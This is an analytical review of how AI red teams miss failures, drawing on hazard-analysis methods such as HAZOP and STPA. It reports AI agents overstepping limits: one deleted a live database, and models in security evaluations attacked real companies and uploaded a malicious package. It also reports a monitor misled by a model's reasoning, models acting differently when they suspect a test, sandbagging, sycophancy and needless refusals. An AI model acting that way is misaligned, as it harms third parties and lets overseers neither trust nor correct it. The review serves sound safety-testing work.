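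This conclusion depends heavily on how they sorted the causes. The largest single cause, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms", which they counted as a deployment failure. One of their examples is a chatbot from the social media company Snap that discussed age-inappropriate subjects with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A red team could have discovered that by registering as a 13-year-old. If they had counted all 398 incidents under the model's behaviour instead, that group would have been the largest, with 594. Li and colleagues put a category with almost the same name under development and evaluation, although they defined it differently. This difference illustrates the warning in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that inconsistent definitions and classifications make incidents hard to compare.

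What developers publish also has gaps. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and their reporting on bias was declining, while outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly. Developers may, however, run tests they don't publish.

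### Famous failures are an availability sample

Incident databases contain what people noticed and thought worth reporting. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, are over-represented. Both of their databases define an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly. Of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main sample, 75 came from one website. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a rise in recorded incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 and calls even these figures severe underestimates.

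Well-known individual cases are an even more selective sample. The best-documented ones come from companies that chose to explain what went wrong, and failures that red teams caught before release are missing. These cases can show that a class of failure gets through testing, but not how often it does or which class is largest. A red team that planned its next exercise entirely around last year's publicized failures would anchor on what is already known.

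### Ordinary use with no attacker

Testers told to make a system misbehave will naturally act like people who want it to misbehave. But most users want help with something, and a system can fail them in ways that no hostile prompt would reveal. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a change freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests that members of the public can find unintended uses that expert red teamers might not anticipate. The paper's argument for this is plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect.

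The best-documented case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why nobody stopped the release.

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles explicitly discouraged it, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these reports against the positive test results and launched the model.

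The formal tests did not look for this failure, and the testers who partly recognised it were overruled. Hiring more imaginative testers might have made no difference, since OpenAI already had a warning and considered it too subjective to act on. The company has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when user trials look good.

This is strong evidence that a serious failure in ordinary use can get past a well-funded developer. It is weaker evidence about red teams, because the testers who noticed something were experienced model designers doing what staff call "vibe checks". But a red team with the same focus on malicious users would have had even less reason to look for such a failure.

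### Long conversations and slow harm

Some failures take time to develop, but most of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed worked only on single exchanges. One who worked on longer conversations had found that models would refuse an open request for something dangerous but could give in over a conversation that hid its purpose.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations with the public, the chatbot became hostile or declared its love for the user. Microsoft explained that sessions of fifteen or more questions could confuse it or draw it into a tone the company had not intended, and limited users to five turns per session. It also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with the search engine for entertainment. This suggests that its testers had not looked for the failure. The model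 is long obsolete, but testers can still underestimate how long people will talk to a chatbot.

Red teams can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Jiao and colleagues discuss a fourteen-year-old who talked with a companion chatbot for months before dying by suicide in 2024. They don't claim that the chatbot caused the death, but point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a rule. Reviewers who judged each reply separately could read the entire history and approve all of it. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

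Agents can also work for a long time without anyone talking to them. In the four cases where Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic says it is now adapting its audits to include runs of thousands of turns.

Good evidence shows that tests neglect long interactions, but how much harm builds up over them is much less certain, because incident databases neglect this harm too.

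### Tools, memory and other agents

A model that behaves well alone may behave badly when combined with other things, and there are far more combinations than anyone can test. Industrial hazard teams also had trouble where one unit or organisation met another, so the prediction that red teams will miss such failures is one of the more natural ones to carry over to AI.

The GPT-4o update is a partial example. It combined several changes, including a new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, and that its memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but not for sycophancy, so testing the whole system can still miss a failure that nobody knows to look for.

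The way a model is deployed can also turn an ordinary error into a dangerous one. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues note that the model's error was unremarkable, but that no person had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. A red team with access only to the detector might have found the false alarm and filed it as a minor accuracy problem.

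The evidence about multi-agent systems is thinner. Under Kumar and colleagues' mapping, InjecAgent has no cases for memory stores or multi-agent systems, which shows a gap in one benchmark. But all four of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, so they don't support the prediction that groups of agents will produce the worst surprises. That prediction is still based mostly on the number of untested combinations.

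### Languages and people missing from the team

Testers can't test for problems they don't know about or judge answers in languages they can't read. A person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. In English, the model answered that it would certainly ruin their vision, and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it told them not to worry and to keep using the phone. A tester who could read only one of these languages would have missed one of the two failures.

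Even testers who know the language may find an output and not know whether to report it. Another interviewee, a researcher working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between their home country and the one where they worked.

The evidence on language is fairly strong, and includes a small test in which Gaikwad got unsafe replies from a model in five languages but none in English. Developers can fix such failures after release, and Gaikwad thinks they have fixed many, but they have to hear about them first, and incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. The evidence on demographic background is weaker, because the Google study of hateful and stereotyped answers found that people's background affected what they recognised but not how often their attacks succeeded.

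Red teams can also easily overlook people who never use the system. Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues analysed harmed someone who had not interacted with the AI. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, for example, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. Red teamers test a system from the user's position, so they may consider how a reply could harm the user, or how the user could misuse it, but overlook harm to a third party, such as a customer whose new address is revealed by a shop's AI assistant.

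### Rare outputs and needless refusals

A red team may look for the right failure in the right way and still miss it because it is very rare. Strictly speaking, this is bad luck rather than a blind spot, but the distinction matters less when no team could run enough tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight evaluation suites and calculated that they were large enough to test for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

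This calculation concerns what tests could establish, not how many failures they missed. Human red teams may do better than a benchmark of the same size because they choose prompts that seem likely to cause failures and follow up on partial successes. That advantage depends on having some idea of where the weakness is.

Red teams can also easily miss needless refusals. A tester trying to make a model produce something harmful will normally count a refusal as a pass. If the developer responds to the red team's findings by making the model more cautious, the next round of results will look better even if the model has started refusing harmless requests. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 14 judged success by looking for phrases typical of refusals, and only three measured usefulness as well.

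Google's Gemini is a well-known case of over-correction. In February 2024, Google stopped it from generating images of people after it had drawn Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

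Google did not make clear whether its testers had seen such images, so they may not have looked for the failure, or may not have recognised it. A tester checking for stereotypes could easily have looked at a varied group of soldiers and recorded a success. One famous case and some lopsided scoring rules make this mechanism plausible, but they don't show how common the problem is.

### Faults in the test itself

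Red teams study a system through a test environment, and they usually assume that the environment works. Anthropic's security tests show that a mistaken assumption can go unnoticed for a long time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which models had to break into simulated machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the environments.

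In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until July 2026, about six months after the earliest break-in, when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted Anthropic to search its records.

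Nobody had looked for this fault, although Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests live would have helped expose it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September it concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

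Anthropic had therefore seen the behaviour in July without recognising it as misaligned. One of its automated monitors made the same mistake during the attack, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. When the researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic also had a faint warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave more weight to strong evidence that people would like the product than to weak evidence of a problem, and it released the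 version without the exercises. It now regards leaving them out as a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has now added one and expects that other gaps remain. These incidents all came from one company and one partner, so they don't show how often test environments are faulty. Closing the connection would also have solved only half of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

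### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a pressure vessel, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A red team could then look for the right failure and be able to recognise it, yet never see it. Such a miss does not fit any of the three labels of not sought, not recognised and overruled.

Models can behave worse under test, as Anthropic found when it tried to recreate its incidents. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The usual worry is that a model will behave better, or seem less capable, under test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have seen models underperform on evaluations in experiments, which they call sandbagging.

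The models were right that the situation was simulated, so the results are hard to interpret. They may have behaved badly only because they recognized the simulation, in which case the figures overstate the danger. But they may also be too quick to conclude that a situation is fake, as Mythos 5 was on the real internet, and could then behave badly in real situations. Anthropic can't fully distinguish between these explanations.

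There is good experimental evidence that a model's behaviour can vary with what it appears to believe about its surroundings. There is much less evidence about how often this has hidden a failure from a human red team, and such evidence would be difficult to collect because the team would have found nothing to report.

### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

Whether a red team has missed a failure also depends on who decides what counts as one. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many left that decision to an automated judge.

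To see how much this matters, the researchers gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, to a fixed set of harmful requests. One researcher also labelled every reply by hand. Most judges found little difference between the models, but two disagreed about which was weaker.

| Judge | Success rate against Llama-2 | Success rate against Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
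| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Some of the disagreement came from plain errors. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 replies from Llama-3 that the human annotator did not count as harmful, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Other differences came from how harm was defined. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed involved misinformation. A red team that relied on it would have elicited these failures but recorded the replies as harmless.

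Overall agreement can make the problem look smaller than it is. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, but they split on 39 of the 48 that the human annotator considered successful attacks. The human labels are also imperfect, because they came from one person, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

People also disagree about whether a harmful-looking reply has to be usable to count as a failure. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that bomb instructions may be inaccurate or fictional and pose no real danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without asking whether anyone could act on it or could have done as well with an ordinary web search. Applying that standard would remove many false alarms from red teams' reports. But it would suit requests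 for weapons much better than sycophancy, where the user may not be trying to do harm and each reply may look harmless on its own.

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harmful, check their judge against a small human-labelled sample, and consider reporting results from more than one judge. Using several judges should expose some mistakes, but it will not reveal a kind of harm that none of the judges' categories covers.

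## Checklists, guide words and structured hazard analysis

A red team can widen its search by bringing in different people, or by giving its existing members prompts that lead them to consider failures they would not have thought of on their own. Prompts have often helped a good deal in trials, but the participants were construction crews, designers, and testers of older language models, so applying the results to red teams requires some argument.

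### What different prompts can do

The Danish safety analysts' hazard tree was a checklist of known failures, and the appliance shop could make its own from a year of complaints. Such a checklist mainly helps with availability, since testers no longer have to remember a failure to look for it. It does little to reduce anchoring on known failures, because it lists only those.

Guide words don't name specific failures, so a team has to apply them to what the system is supposed to do and work out what the result would look like. This should reduce both availability bias and anchoring, because a team that must consider the reverse of a refund has to think beyond the failures it already knows.

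A team can also model the system's parts and how they affect one another, then search the system part by part. This should help against satisficing and returning to wherever the last success was, because anyone can see which parts the team has not examined. But a model can also cause omission neglect, as the London clinic's diagram may have done.

Most methods in use combine approaches. HAZOP, for example, applies guide words to a model of the plant. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten operating companies and found that most also gave their HAZOP teams an in-house list of prompts for each guide word.

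These aids do little to reduce confirmation bias or deference, because a team can go through every prompt and dismiss each one. To counter these problems, Primatech suggests adding a devil's advocate, who looks for evidence against the team's views, and a senior engineer who has never worked with the process.

### Five guide words and a refund

Suppose the shop gives its assistant a memory of past conversations and a tool for paying refunds. A HAZOP team would start with the design intent, which is what the designers want to happen. The assistant should refund the right amount, once, for everything the customer returned. It should also remember what will be useful to the same customer next time and forget whatever the customer asks it to forget.

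Primatech lists seven standard guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Some have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. "More" refers only to quantity, "as well as" means that the whole intention happens together with something else, and "part of" means that only some of the intention happens. Here are five of the seven, applied to the shop's assistant.

| Guide word | Applied to | Possible failure | Would an attacker try this without prompts? |
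|---|---|---|---|
| No | Refund | The payment system is down. The assistant says the money is on its way, but none arrives. | Probably not |
| More | Refund | The customer asks again after a slow reply, and the assistant pays twice. | Probably |
| As well as | Memory | On a shared account, the assistant recalls what one holder said, and also what the other said, including a new address. | Probably not |
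| Part of | Refund | The assistant refunds a cooker but leaves the customer paying for its monthly insurance. | Probably not |
| Reverse | Memory | A widower asks the assistant to forget his wife's orders. It stores the request and greets him by mentioning it. | Probably not |

The last column is a guess about testers who pose as thieves or pranksters. They would look for the double refund first, because it pays. The other four failures hurt customers without benefiting anybody, so a tester posing as a thief has no reason to look for them.

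Guide words help a team ask questions, but the team needs its own knowledge to answer them. "As well as memory" means nothing by itself, and for phrases like this Primatech advises teams to ask what else could be happening at the same time. In a pipe, "as well as flow" might be a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe. For the shop's assistant, the question is what else it might remember, and someone on the team has to know that couples share accounts and sometimes separate. A team without that knowledge might write "remembers irrelevant details" and move on.

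The results also depend on how well the team has described the design intent. Primatech complains that teams often pick process variables from a checklist instead of working out what the designers intended, and so miss scenarios. If the shop had written only "remembers past conversations", reading out the other holder's address would count as intended behaviour. This problem is worse for AI than for process plants. The intent of a refund tool is easy to state, but the intent of a general chatbot is something like "be helpful", and it is hard to say what the guide word "part of" would mean when applied to that.

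Analysts also apply guide words to one function at a time. The assistant might remember last year's refund and refuse this year's because of it. This failure involves both the memory and refund functions, so analysts may miss it when they examine each one separately. HAZOP teams address this by adding what Primatech calls global nodes, which cover the whole process or several parts of it together.

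### Memory aids on building sites

The most careful trials of prompts come from construction. Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, tested a method that reminds crews of different kinds of energy, such as gravity, pressure and temperature. The idea is that injuries happen when energy escapes, so a worker who goes through them one by one should think of hazards they would miss if asked only "what could go wrong today?"

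In the trials described in the Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition*, researchers noted which hazards a crew identified at its safety meeting before a four-hour work period. Two safety managers and a researcher then watched the work and listed the hazards the crew met. The three crews at each site started using the new method at different times, after six, eight and ten work periods. If each crew improves when it starts using the method, the weather or a new site manager is unlikely to be the reason.

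Before the change, the six crews identified 38% of the hazards on average. Albert and colleagues report a weighted average improvement of 31 percentage points. Individual crews gained between 15 and 38 points, with an unweighted average of about 25. Even after the change, the crews started work without mentioning roughly a third of the hazards.

The improvement is large and probably real, but it's less clear that the energy types caused it. The crews' supervisors also received feedback on the quality of their meetings and goals for improving them. The Construction Industry Institute tested two other tools, a simulated building site and a magnetic board for displaying hazards, which produced gains of 27 and 30 points. All three tools combined the energy types with feedback, so the trials can't separate their effects. The observers presumably also knew which crews had started using the new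 method.

Prompts also seem to help people who work from drawings. Hallowell and Hansen (2016), in *Measuring and improving designer hazard recognition skill*, report that designers could identify 38% of construction hazards from design documents, and that energy prompts improved their skill by 27%. No prompt could have helped with about a quarter of the hazards, which were impossible to identify at the design stage.

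*Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020) suggests what people miss without prompts. Shown photographs of building sites, 287 workers recognised over 60% of the gravity hazards, but only about 15% of the pressure hazards, 8% of the chemical hazards and 5% of the radiation hazards. The materials may explain some of this difference, because a photograph shows an unguarded edge better than it shows fumes, and the set contained only five pressure hazards and five radiation hazards. But availability, the tendency to rely on what comes to mind easily, would also produce this sort of pattern, and adding the word "chemical" to a prompt card takes little effort.

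The evidence about injuries themselves is weaker. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Annual Safety in Practice Report* (2025) puts recordable injuries about 43% below baseline at companies that adopted a wheel of energy types. But companies that adopt a new safety tool often make other changes at the same time.

Red teams can't simply reuse the energy wheel from construction safety. Nearly every physical injury on a building site involves some form of energy, so a short list of energy types can cover almost all of them. Nobody has an equally short list for the harms AI can do, and thinking about gravity or pressure won't help a red team discover that a model leaks someone's address.

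### Lists of abilities to test

The closest evidence from AI is now several years old. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models. Despite its name, it lists abilities a model should have, such as understanding negation or the order of events, rather than known failures. Testers combine these abilities with three types of test: simple cases, changes that should not affect the answer, and changes that should move the answer in a particular direction. This is much like combining process variables with guide words.

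Eighteen people with some training in language technology spent two hours testing a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six got no list of abilities to test, six got short descriptions of the abilities, and six got the descriptions and templates for producing many test cases quickly.

| Average per person | No list | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
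| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list alone. The researchers counted abilities using their own list, which favours the people who had read it. Each group also had only six people. But the number of significant bugs also more than doubled, and a person who had written none of the tests gave the bugs nearly the same severity ratings. The model tested is now obsolete, but there is no obvious reason people would be better at remembering to test negation today.

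The method also helped experts. A Microsoft team spent about five hours applying it to a commercial product that had already been through many rounds of testing and repair, and found many bugs the team had not known about.

A later study had a more mixed result. In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) argue that testers tend to search near problems they have already found and neglect the rest of the space. They built Weaver, which uses a language model to suggest related subjects to test. Twenty graduate students looked for mistakes in ChatGPT's classification of opinions on feminism and climate change, once with Weaver's suggestions and once without. With the suggestions, they identified 57.6% more subjects worth testing, and more varied ones. When they worked without suggestions, they increasingly came up with variations on subjects they already had.

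However, students found about eleven failing test cases per session with or without suggestions. Yang and colleagues expect that people without suggestions would run out of subjects in longer sessions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The 57.6% is also a generous measure, because it includes subjects that students selected from the suggestions as well as those they invented. The study shows that prompts can widen a testing plan, but not that they help a team find more failures in half an hour.

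### HAZOP and its rivals

Many of the people who compare HAZOP with another method are promoting the other method, as MacGregor was. Leveson makes the most ambitious challenge to the older methods. She thinks their assumptions about accidents are incomplete.

On the older view, an accident is a chain of events that begins when a component fails or a process deviates from its normal state. Leveson accepts that this still happens, but points out that software doesn't wear out or break like a valve. When software contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended in a situation where that was dangerous. Operators now spend more time supervising automatic systems, and they make mistakes because they are confused about what the system is doing.

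The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant is one of Leveson's examples. As pressure rose in the reactor, an automatic device closed to keep liquid out of the system that burned off waste gas. The device worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas, and the pressure kept rising. The belief that the chemicals could not react was once well supported. Scientists had tested the original catalyst, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests.

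Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

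At the shop, the assistant controls the refund tool, and a manager can switch the tool off. One dangerous command would be to switch it off too late. When the analysts ask how that might happen, they may find that the manager learns about refunds from a report the next morning, by which time the assistant could have paid out thousands of pounds. This delay can happen without anything breaking, and a red team that only types messages to the assistant would never see the report.

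Defenders of HAZOP can reasonably reply that it already looks for deviations as well as broken parts, and that a team can apply guide words to control loops and written procedures. Primatech attributes missed scenarios to incomplete descriptions of the design intent, and says teams should include an engineer who knows the control system. But this reply could excuse almost any miss. MacGregor observes that people usually blame HAZOP's failures on an inexperienced leader or poor support from management, and rarely on the method. Leveson defends STPA in a similar way, though, objecting that it often did badly in published comparisons because the teams using it were beginners.

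The comparison that Leveson considers most scientific took place at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team studied its system for removing carbon dioxide and produced 436 actions. The team missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve when another unit tripped, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. It found the problem with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

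This is impressive, but the comparison favored STPA. The plant's HAZOP had already missed the cause of a fire when the STPA team began, so on that question STPA could only match or beat it. A fairer test would choose plants at random and count what each method missed that the other found. The fire is also a single event. And since two London hospital teams using the same method produced very different lists, a second HAZOP team might have noticed the valve as well. None of these comparisons included a second team using the original method, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the different method and how much from looking again.

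### Engineering methods applied to AI

Rismani, who has done much of the work in this area, has tried both failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on AI. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies them to a text-to-image generator for artists. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. They then analysed how developers prepare the training data, how developers combine the generator with filters, and how an artist uses the result. Applying one method to one of these stages took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

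In all, they listed more than 50 possible failures and hazards, including some they had not seen in research or the media. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words or words that particular social groups use, so the generator would work badly for artists from those groups. They found this failure with both methods. FMEA was particularly thorough on the steps of a process, while STPA also exposed problems between teams, such as the people responsible for ethics sending their filter requirements too late.

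This shows that the methods can produce plausible and unfamiliar ideas without detailed knowledge of the model, but they may not have been necessary, because nobody spent the same number of hours thinking about the system without them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that they did the analyses themselves, that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and that the results depend heavily on how the analyst maps the system. They did not check whether the predicted failures occur.

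*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) into guidelines for AI, with additions for systems whose workings are opaque and whose abilities are uncertain. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to the most advanced models. Some leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument and found technical and organisational contributing causes that the outline had not spelled out.

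The outline was not meant to be complete, so this was more a demonstration than a test. Mylius also says that other systematic methods might have led to similar results. If so, whether a developer uses any such method may matter more than which one, and the choice between HAZOP and STPA matters less than the people debating it suggest.

Mylius considers several objections to STPA. Companies may find it slow and expensive, but they can begin with the losses they fear most. Two Google engineers working part-time for five months found defects and said that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Few AI companies employ people who know the method, but someone who already works in system safety could learn it in a few weeks. Critics also call it subjective, but Mylius replies that there is too little data on unprecedented disasters for quantitative methods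 to do better.

That last reply is fair about estimating risk, but for blind spots the worrying judgement is the earlier one about what belongs on the diagram. Mylius proposes a small trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and compare the results and the cost with the company's existing list. The trial would be more informative if another pair spent the same time on the threat without STPA.

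Testers who can only prompt a model couldn't check many of the hazards on such a list, such as one team sending another its requirements too late. A red team could test the hazards it can and leave the others to people with access to the company's records and staff.

### Lists that narrow a search

The main objection to prompts is that people look for what is on the list and then stop. Uddin and colleagues cite earlier arguments that workers with a checklist may develop tunnel vision and that everyone may feel falsely secure once a site passes, but they don't measure either effect. The fault-tree experiments lend the objection some support, since people who saw a shortened list hardly allowed for what was missing. The Construction Industry Institute had good results with its tool for safety meetings, but advises companies not to turn it into a checklist.

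The CheckList study is some evidence that a list does not narrow people's attention. People without the list tested fewer areas than those who had it, and all of those areas were on the list. The people who had it also thought of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had not, and the Microsoft team proposed new abilities to test, such as handling both sentences and whole paragraphs.

The kind of entry on a list may matter. A tester who reads a subject such as "negation" still has to invent something to try, while a finished failure such as "the assistant swore at a customer" is much easier to copy, like the toys with balls that students saw before designing their own. If this is right, lists of subjects or guide words should do less harm than lists of past incidents, but none of these studies compared them directly.

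A common remedy is to let people search freely before they see the list, as the Ministry of Defence guide recommends for SWIFT. This takes little effort and preserves ideas that the list might have suppressed. However, none of the trials described here tested whether this order works better than starting with the list, and testers who search freely can become attached to whatever they find in the first hour. If each of the shop's testers privately writes down ideas and hands them in before opening the checklist, the shop can at least count how many are missing from the checklist, and a high count would suggest that it needs revising.

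Another remedy is to add an open category for anything the list misses. The fault-tree experiments suggest that this won't achieve much by itself, since even the shortened diagrams had such a category. The shop's "other" category would probably work better with a full day and a person in charge of it than with the last hour on Friday. Primatech similarly suggests that a quality manager can watch for omissions in HAZOP.

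The most useful remedy may be a grid that shows what the team has not tried. The shop's assistant answers questions, looks up orders, changes deliveries, pays refunds and remembers conversations. Pairing these five functions with seven guide words gives 35 squares. The team can cross out the few that make no sense. If the team has tried 20 of the rest, the manager can see which ones remain, which a list of eleven failures would not show.

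Some of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed kept records of this kind, with an entry for every guide word even when the team found no hazard. Others recorded only the items that needed action, so a later reader could not tell whether the team had dismissed a deviation or never considered it. Similarly, a reader of a red-team report that lists only successful attacks cannot tell which other attacks the team tried.

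A ticked square is weak evidence of thorough testing, though. In the CheckList study, people without templates often picked the right ability to test but still missed the bug because they tried too few variations. It would be better to record each attempt the team made. Filling in squares is also dull. Rushton and colleagues point out that HAZOP's repetition gives a team two chances to notice the same hazard, but can also bore people into suggesting fewer causes. A team with 35 squares to fill before a deadline may give the last ten very little thought.

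A grid also cannot show that a row is missing. Both groups at the London clinic could have filled in every square and still had no row for family doctors. Somebody who did not draw up the grid should therefore check its headings before testing begins. At the shop, this might be the person who answers the phones, who would probably ask why there was no row for the couriers.

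## Automated tools and AI assistance for red teams

Software can help a red team in three ways. It can search faster for known kinds of harm, for example by sending the appliance shop's assistant ten thousand differently worded requests for a stranger's address. It can suggest kinds of harm that the testers have not considered, such as a leak between two people who share an account. It can record what the team has tried. Most of the evidence that software outperforms people concerns faster searching. That should help least with blind spots, because more effort of the same kind doesn't find them.

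### Automating a HAZOP

Engineers have been trying to automate HAZOP since the 1970s, largely because a team of experts is expensive. Pasman and Rogers review the attempts in *HAZOP*. In a rule-based system, experts write general rules, such as "if a pump stops, the flow after it falls", and the program applies each rule wherever the plant drawing shows the relevant equipment. A model-based system represents the plant as a network of variables, with arrows showing how a change in one affects another. Many programs combine the two.

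Suppose a tank has one pipe in and one pipe out. More flow in raises the level, and more flow out lowers it. To explain "more level", the program follows the arrows from cause to effect backwards and finds that too much is coming in or too little is going out. It then follows them forwards to find the consequence, an overflow. In a plant with hundreds of variables, it can trace chains that a tired team would miss, but only if someone has drawn every arrow in them.

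One such program, HAZID, read a description of a plant, built the network, used rules about fluids to discard impossible scenarios, and removed duplicates. McCoy and colleagues, who described the program around 2000, reported that only about 10% to 30% of its scenarios were correct and useful. Other developers claim much better results, but according to Pasman and Rogers, nobody has organised a proper comparison of the systems.

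The HAZID figure measures what share of the listed hazards are real, but not how many real hazards the list misses. If the program lists 200 scenarios, the 20 to 60 good ones may include several that a team would have missed. But the team has to read at least 140 bad ones to find them, and hazard teams already complain of boredom.

Some later programs draw on earlier studies instead. PetroHAZOP, which the Chinese petrochemical industry uses, compares each new problem with a store of over 900 cases. This should reduce availability bias, because the program keeps every case. It also closely resembles anchoring on known failures, because the program finds whatever is similar to the cases it has.

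Trevor Kletz, an engineer who was there when HAZOP began, was impressed by a model-based system from Purdue University. But he warned that a serious hazard may depend on something that isn't on the drawing, which the team knows about and at least one member brings up. MacGregor's comparisons bear this out, since only the human teams thought of hail and forest fires.

This may be why automation has worked best as a supplement to manual study. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) reviews more than thirty years of using these techniques, including several full-scale validation studies. Combining them with manual study significantly improved the quality of the HAZOP and made it somewhat more efficient. Taylor was assessing techniques from personal practice and so was not a neutral judge, but the article also tries to explain why automated HAZOP has never replaced manual HAZOP.

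### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models remove one obstacle, since nobody has to write rules for them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant drawing and had each produce a complete worksheet. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. That is not much better than HAZID, although the two studies may have judged scenarios differently.

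The gap between those two scores is a warning that a worksheet can use the same terms as an expert's and still connect a cause to the wrong consequence. A manager who skims the worksheet would probably miss the error.

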